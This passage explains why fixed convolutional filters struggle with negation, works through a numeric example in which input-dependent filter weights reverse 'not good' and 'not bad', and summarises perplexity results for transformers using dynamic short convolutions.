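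A fixed filter also has the limitation that appeared in Jacovi and colleagues' slot scores, where "not" contributed −3.40 whatever adjective followed. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, illustrate it with "the old can opener" and "the old can swim". The first three words are the same, but the fourth determines how they fit together. Their solution is to let the current word set the filter's weights. (One of the colleagues is Yoon Kim, who designed the 2014 classifier.)

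The same idea would help with negation. Suppose one entry of the word vectors is 2 for "good", −2 for "bad" and 3 for "not", and a filter of width 2 computes $y_t = x_t + w\,x_{t-1}$. With a fixed weight of $w=-1$, "not good" scores $2-3=-1$, but "not bad" scores $-2-3=-5$, which is worse than "bad". If the weight instead depends on the current word, with $w_t = -x_t/2$, it is −1 at "good" and +1 at "bad". The single filter then reverses both adjectives, since "not good" still scores −1 and "not bad" scores $-2+3=1$.

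Sieberling and colleagues did not test negation, so it is unknown whether trained filters do this. In their artificial task, a network had to look up keys of one, two or three symbols, and a marker after each key gave its length. Filters that adapted to the marker did better than fixed ones. They also tested ordinary language modelling using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A transformer with 300 million parameters scored 19.12 without convolutions, 18.66 with fixed filters and about 18.1 with adaptive filters of width 4.

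Only part of that improvement can come from word patterns. An adaptive filter of width 1 rescales the current word's own values without using neighbouring words, yet it achieved about two-thirds of the total gain, lowering perplexity to 18.42. Width 2 lowered it to 18.17 and width 3 to 18.08, and wider filters gave no further improvement. These models can also use attention to connect words that are further apart.
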